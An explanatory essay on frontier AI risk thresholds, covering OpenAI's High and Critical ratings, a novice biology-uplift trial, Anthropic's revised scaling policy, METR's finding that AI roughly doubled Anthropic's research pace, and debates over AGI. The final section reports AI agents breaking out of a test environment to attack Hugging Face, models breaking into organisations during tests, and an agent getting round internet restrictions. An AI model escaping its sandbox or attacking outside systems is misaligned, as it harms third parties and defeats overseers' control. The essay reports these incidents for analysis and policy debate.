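OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer by itself. OpenAI's test for High biological capability was whether a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the system as High. On 5 February 2026, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattacks. It had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule it out.

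OpenAI faced the same question about the Critical level with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached that level in cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities.

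OpenAI resolved the doubt about Astra in 25 days, while Anthropic's doubts about biology lasted for many months. This is probably because testers can let a model attack copies of real software and see whether it gets in, but they can't run a comparable test for biological weapons. Astra also shows that a model can cross a threshold before the developer can prove it. But a single case doesn't show how often precautionary ratings turn out to be right.

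Outsiders can't tell from these ratings how likely the developer thinks it is that a model has crossed the line. OpenAI rated a model High when it could not rule out that the model qualified, and it would have given the same rating to one that clearly did. If developers published a probability range with each rating, such as 10% to 40%, governments and other companies could make their own calculations.

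### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

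For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Only 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded (4 of 77), compared with 6.6% of the group without it (5 of 76). One more or one fewer success in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

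Other results suggest that the models gave some help. In the AI group, 69% of participants grew cells, against 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they registered in advance.

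The upper end of that range makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and users. But the range still includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Even if the figure were exactly 1.4, people could dispute whether the help was "significant" enough to cross Anthropic's threshold.

It is also unclear how well the participants represent an attacker. They had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might get more help from the same models, although participants who used them more did no better at growing cells. An attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

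The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had come out earlier that month. The result is good evidence that high scores on biology tests overstate what novices can do with a model's help, since OpenAI's o3, one of the models the novices used, had scored twice as high as expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But it can't rule out a risk from the models that developers had to make decisions about by then.

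### The zone of ambiguity

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial but called the results ambiguous, and it noted that more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

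Anthropic's cautious approach had worked internally. The threshold gave staff a reason to treat safeguards as a condition of release, and they built the classifiers and put ASL-3 into practice at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first.

Anthropic had also hoped to persuade governments and other developers to act by showing them evidence that a model had reached one of its thresholds. It says this mostly failed. The company could apply safeguards to its own models while unsure whether they had reached a threshold, but that uncertainty made "a weak external case" for measures across the industry.

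A company can follow the 5% rule at its own expense. When it asks a legislature to impose costs on competitors, it is asking for a change from the status quo and has to justify it. Legislators can easily answer "we can't rule it out" with "then come back when you know". The burden of proof therefore shifts from the developer to whoever wants the law, though the evidence is the same. Better biology tests would help, as would a law requiring each developer to make the case for safety, because no one would then have to prove danger first.

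### What version 3.0 changed

The same day, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed the line, the model needed the safeguards for the next level. If they weren't ready, the company would use temporary measures of equal strength. If that was impossible, it would withdraw the model or delete its files, and would not train an equally capable model until the company's security was good enough.

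Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help people make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, for example, the company plans to extend safeguards as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which each developer should make a strong argument that the model would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security good enough to stop most governments from stealing the model.

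The recommendation still puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. Otherwise, if Anthropic cannot rule out danger at the higher levels, it can respond by publishing an account of the risk, whereas the old policy would have required stronger safeguards or a halt. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and reports its progress on them.

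Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting a model's files as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

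### Removing a commitment as it begins to bind

The main criticism is that Anthropic gave up its promise to stop when it could no longer easily show that its models were far below the threshold. While they were far below it, the promise required no sacrifice. Quinn's self-torturer would be doing much the same if he decided in advance to stop at setting 10 and reconsidered at setting 9. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

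Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions allowed it to drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them, in almost every conversation, to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. If staff were saying this, the fact that the policy allowed revisions is a weak defence.

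In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and that reporting too high a risk while defending the release won't have the same effect. They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably, partly because no other developer explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep.

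In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra before it knew that the model was Critical, which is some evidence that a developer will stop work while in doubt. But the pause was partial and short, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a long halt while its competitors continued. Anthropic added a sentence to its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it may still pause whenever it thinks it appropriate.

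Williams and Freund report another argument for the rewrite. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it, and the public may get a misleading picture of the risk. This is a real problem, but instead of removing the consequence, the company could let someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 leaves that decision with Anthropic and requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

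## A disputed line: AI that speeds up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research enough to cross one of the company's own thresholds. Researchers from METR studied much the same question using Anthropic's internal data. If today's models help build better ones, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than people can test for them.

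Most capability thresholds describe something a single model can or can't do. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research mainly describes a pace of progress, which only a series of models can show. Reviewers could therefore be right that no individual model crosses the line, even if the company has.

### How Anthropic defined a doubling

Anthropic wrote the line into its policy in October 2024. A model would cross the line if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute, and the acceleration would be dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

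Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average over that period. Two years at that rate give 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. But its separate estimates for computation and algorithms multiply to only 11.8-fold a year, or about 140-fold over two years. Growth of 300-fold in one year would therefore count as dramatic against the lower baseline but not the higher one.

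Anthropic has since replaced effective compute with the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the newer definition of a doubling as the same progress "in one year as one would see in two years at baseline". On a scale like the ECI, where steady progress adds the same number of points every year, a doubling means gaining twice as many points a year.

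Anthropic has also changed the baseline, and now compares its pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from more staff or chips would not count. Progress must also seem likely to speed up further if the trend continued. Anthropic can cross the line by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

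A model would also cross the line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That is a far higher bar than the 2024 standard of a single entry-level researcher. Anthropic doesn't think its models are close to it, so the dispute is about the doubling.

Anthropic warns that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Experiments also need computing power, and researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. As a rough illustration, suppose that

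pace = √L

where L is how many times more work the researchers get done with AI than without it. If they get twice as much done, progress speeds up only 1.4 times, and they need to get four times as much done to double the pace. Nobody knows the true relationship, which makes it hard to infer the pace of progress from anything that measures only how busy or productive people are.

### The February report and METR's objections

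In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because evidence had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

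METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all the work. A model that can't replace a researcher may still save her half her time. By the summer, whether AI could speed up research in this way had become the main question.

Outsiders could not easily check the February argument either. As METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

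### Estimates from Anthropic's own documents

In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", in a passage quoted in forecastingaifutures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It did not share the details, and the statement did not cover any gains it could not identify.

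In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup of 2025, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then. METR, which saw the private version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. That fits Anthropic's statement, but readers could not have known from the statement how close the figure was to 2.

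Anthropic then gave figures in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. The figure in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. These estimates don't form a rising curve, because September's "at least 1.5" is compatible with METR's 1.97 for July, and each new estimate drew on different models.

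### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

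The main evidence came from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on it before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models that lifted this figure above the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card include three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

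METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though only on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz writes that METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that the researchers found a doubling because they were looking for one.

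METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% applies to the whole increase from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.72 and everything else 0.18. METR called its attribution very uncertain, but a much lower share would still meet the policy's condition, which is only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration.

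Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw some signs that AI would soon do more research without human help. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the assessment and was not confident that it had understood them all.

### Evidence the public cannot see

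Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could say that its conclusions depended on this evidence but could not publish the evidence, and it admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is in charge of carrying out the policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what caused the speedup could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

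The argument is reasonable grounds for withholding the full text from the public, because a method that speeds up Anthropic's research would probably speed up other companies' too. But it isn't a reason to stop a government from seeing the text in confidence. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

The redactions also don't make METR's conclusion wrong. METR saw the evidence and had no financial reason to exaggerate. But METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence, so another careful group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

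### Doubts about the index and the surveys

Like the ECI, AECI mostly measures performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in judgement and originality. But METR also saw cases in which AECI had risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so it could also understate progress.

The estimate also varied with how METR chose to analyse the index, from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include 1.1 because it reflects only chance variation within one analysis.

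When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one.

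Staff surveys suggest a much bigger effect. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that figure. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from the pace of a whole company.

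People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, and can even believe it speeds them up when it slows them down. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the experiment doesn't rule out that current staff benefit from AI.

Answers also vary with the question. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One possible reason is that AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before.

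Code can be counted without relying on people's opinions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried. He assumed that a line of code is still as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with him. Even if he is right, doubling output would multiply the pace of research by only 1.4 under the square-root formula, and the twelvefold productivity in the polls would multiply it by 3.5.

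### One year's growth against different baselines

The answer can depend on the choice of baseline even if nobody disputes the index. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, without much help from AI. In 2026 the company uses AI heavily and its models gain 30 points.

| Baseline | Points a year | How 30 points compares | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
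| First year, 2023 | 10 | 3.0 times | Yes |
| Average of 2023 to 2025 | 14 | 2.1 times | Yes |
| Fastest earlier year, 2025 | 18 | 1.7 times | No |
| Earlier trend continued to 2026 | 22 | 1.4 times | No |

The yearly gain was already growing by 4 points a year, so the company could have expected about 22 points in 2026 without AI. Comparing against the average counts this growth as part of the acceleration. Anthropic's current policy uses baselines like those in the last two rows, so Anthropic is less likely to credit AI with a speedup that would have happened anyway.

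METR raised the same problem with its own estimate. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. If METR's baseline were 10% higher, the factor of 1.9 would drop to 1.7. If it were 5% lower, the factor would be 2.0, so an error of a few per cent in the baseline is enough to move the result across the line.

Comparing Anthropic's pace with what it would have been without AI makes a larger difference. If other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old rate, as METR's guess of 80% implies, the actual pace was 1.6 times what it would have been without AI. The same data can therefore support both the claim that progress has about doubled and the claim that AI has not yet doubled it.

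That baseline will probably get harder to estimate, because Anthropic's staff now use AI for so much of their work that fewer and fewer recent projects show how fast the work would have gone without it. The comparison with the fastest earlier progress has the advantage of being based on something that happened, as long as Anthropic publishes the dates and the rate and doesn't later add years in which AI helped substantially.

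### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

In its review of the August Risk Report, METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, but most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. From her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the threshold "has already been crossed", though Anthropic had not declared this. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report in the coming weeks on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

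An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle the disagreement, because 2 lies well inside the interval. Cotra's view is reasonable if "about double" is enough, or if the pace is still rising. A reader who wants good evidence of a full doubling, against a baseline that allows for progress without AI, can reasonably say METR did not provide it. The answer depends partly on who bears the burden of proof, as it does in the zone of ambiguity for biological weapons.

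Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph in Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

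Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed another amendment on 10 November, this time with a price range for the shares. According to Zinner, the new version contained a determination that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed the sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

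The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's pace. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has crossed the line, but she relied on evidence of past progress, while Anthropic relied on a forecast.

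A good reason to let forecasts count is that measured progress over the past year lags behind a change in pace. If a company's pace doubles overnight, its progress over the previous twelve months will be 1.25 times normal after three months, 1.5 times after six, and twice normal only after a full year. A company that waited for a full year of results would do a year of accelerated research before any new precautions began.

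Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its redactions to METR's assessment also covered forecasts for future models. Anthropic could publish a dated range, such as a pace of 1.8 to 2.5 times the baseline by the middle of 2027, without revealing how it expects to reach it. Others could then compare the forecast with what happens.

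### What Anthropic has to do now

The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do if the line is crossed, but does not oblige it to stop. One plan, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", is to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that research done largely by AI could become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

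Anthropic also plans to do ambitious security research and to check systematically whether its models behave as intended, partly by examining their internal workings. It wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around a model's safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding such flaws. Risk Reports are to describe the progress of this work, and outside reviewers are to examine the reports.

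Mowshowitz had called version 3.0 of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" long before Anthropic crossed the line. But he thought some parts mattered, including the regular Risk Reports and the points at which senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances in capability. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of its determination.

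On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before that training starts, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

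A six-week delay is short, but it is more concrete than most of the plans in the policy. It also comes before training rather than before release, which matters because a model can speed up research without being released. Amodei has also proposed laws that would limit the use of AI to build more capable AI, give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, and let regulators block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

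## Deciding whether a single point of departure is needed

Anthropic and its reviewers argued for months over whether the company had crossed a line it had drawn itself. Some people think looking for such a line is a mistake, because nothing important happens at any one level of capability. Others think AI has already crossed the most important line.

### AGI as a milestone

The point of departure people mention most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In May 2025 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AGI is not a milestone. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes their view that treating it as one is "seductive but misguided".

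Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The people who built the bomb could see at once that it worked, and its use helped to end a war within weeks. A model could meet some definition of AGI and change little for years, because companies would still have to build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work. Electricity, for example, took decades to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. In their view, nobody can tell on release day whether a model will transform anything, so an announcement that AGI has arrived gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

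*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025, addresses the central disagreement. Narayanan described how long it takes for nearly everyone to adopt a technology. Cotra was worried about the first harmful use, which takes only one user, and criminals don't wait for regulators or cautious customers. Suppose 500 groups could use a new model for an attack, and each has a 1% chance of doing so within a year. About five will probably try, which is slow adoption, but the chance that at least one will is over 99%.

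Cotra then asked what Narayanan would do if a trial showed that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. He would prefer to tighten controls on the materials. But if the evidence was compelling, and attackers couldn't simply switch to a freely available model, he could imagine that some kind of pause would be justified. So the case against treating AGI as a milestone is compatible with setting a threshold for one dangerous ability, like the thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks.

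Cotra also proposed a way to test whether the effects would stay gradual. Outsiders would look inside the AI companies to see whether staff were rapidly giving AI systems authority over teams, purchases and large sums of money. Narayanan agreed that finding this would substantially change his views. METR had something like that access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. It found faster progress, but Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, so Narayanan could fairly say that nobody has yet found the evidence Cotra described.

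### What followed when people said AGI had arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They hold machines to the same standard as people, so they don't require a machine to do everything, because no single person can. Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three levels of evidence they use: ordinary conversation; expert work, such as winning olympiad medals; and revolutionary science, which hardly any humans achieve. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judge that the best models have reached the first two.

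They also admit that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They think people can still recognise clear cases on either side, such as humans and pocket calculators.

Several philosophers objected in the comments on that page. Tim Maudlin wrote that a big enough table of replies to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so good answers alone are weak evidence of intelligence. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss tasks that need a body, calling them a human bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, criticizes the question more than the answer.

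A decision-maker has more reason to ask what would follow if Chen and colleagues were right. Johnson reports that they consider responsible design and shared governance urgent because AI systems are becoming more autonomous. They don't count autonomy as part of intelligence, so by their reasoning governance would be just as urgent if models were equally autonomous but fell short of AGI.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 was a second test. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see Astra as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But the launch materials omitted OpenAI's own benchmark of such work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI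 Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Days before the release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

The arrival of AGI would once have had legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an arrangement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies therefore needed a definition they could apply. A 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies decided that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later they stopped making their terms depend on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments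 to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032.

When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that contracts no longer depended on the term and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that "AGI" has become a marketing term.

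The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, since the new agreement also lets OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. Even so, two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried to use a profit figure and then a panel to determine when AGI had been reached, and ended up using calendar dates instead. This suggests that it would be hard to write AGI into a law.

No public duty depended on the announcement either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that the American government's review of the model was voluntary, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. OpenAI did keep Astra's full abilities from ordinary users, but it did so because it had given the model a Critical rating for cyberattacks.

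### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has argued against looking for a single moment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden change, so it at first held back GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness" and believes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

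Part of the case is practical. If a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 uses, a company that tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of missing the mistake, but users will run into it about a hundred times in a million uses. The other part is social. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

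But a gradual transition can still be fast. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, points out in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it stays on the trend of past data. METR's time horizons have roughly stayed on trend while growing about 40-fold in two years. Smooth progress at that rate is little help to a legislature that needs three years to pass a law. A later essay on OpenAI's site predicts that the systems of the next few years will bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and calls for extreme caution.

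The other reply is that apparent adaptation may be habituation, as with the Twitter users who stopped remarking on unusual weather. Both reduce public alarm, so opinion polls can't show which is happening. A record of how many days companies take to fix a published security flaw would be a better guide.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

Some people accept that AI may become dangerous but expect a warning that everyone will recognise. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no such warning would come. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

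In Yudkowsky's view, people stay in a smoky room because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm gets them to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to go. He expected no event to do the same for AGI. He thought experts would still disagree shortly before it arrived, and anyone waiting for general agreement that it was time to act would wait too long.

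In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, disputed the psychology. A student who sees two others sitting calmly may reasonably infer that the smoke is harmless, so the experiment doesn't show that embarrassment kept people in their seats. She also argued that people often respond to serious risks as evidence builds up, without anything like an alarm. The disagreement affects what a worried person should do, because a signal that makes it acceptable to act would help people who are embarrassed, but people who are unsure need better evidence.

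### The summer of 2026 as a test

The strongest candidate so far for a fire alarm came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

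People drew very different conclusions. According to Live Science, Elon Musk counted such incidents as signs that AI had reached the singularity, the point after which nobody can predict or control it. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed "incompetence on both sides", because engineers routinely seal off test systems properly. Gary Marcus thought OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack if they had been switched on. Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wanted OpenAI to publish far more detail so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

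The incidents changed how developers acted. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training. In late September, after another agent had got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a second, broader pause. It also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia set up an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share defensive tools.

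They did not lead to a binding limit on training, or to agreement among governments that one was needed. President Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord he signed with six technology companies that week is voluntary. His government did agree with China on a channel for AI incidents. OpenAI released Astra less than eight weeks after the attack.

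OpenAI's own threshold didn't settle the matter either. Platformer asked the company whether the case met its Critical standard and got no reply, according to *A big week for AI denialism*. The first model OpenAI rated as Critical was Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, according to a headline from ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A developer that relied only on capability thresholds could therefore have had the year's most alarming incident without any of its rules requiring a response.

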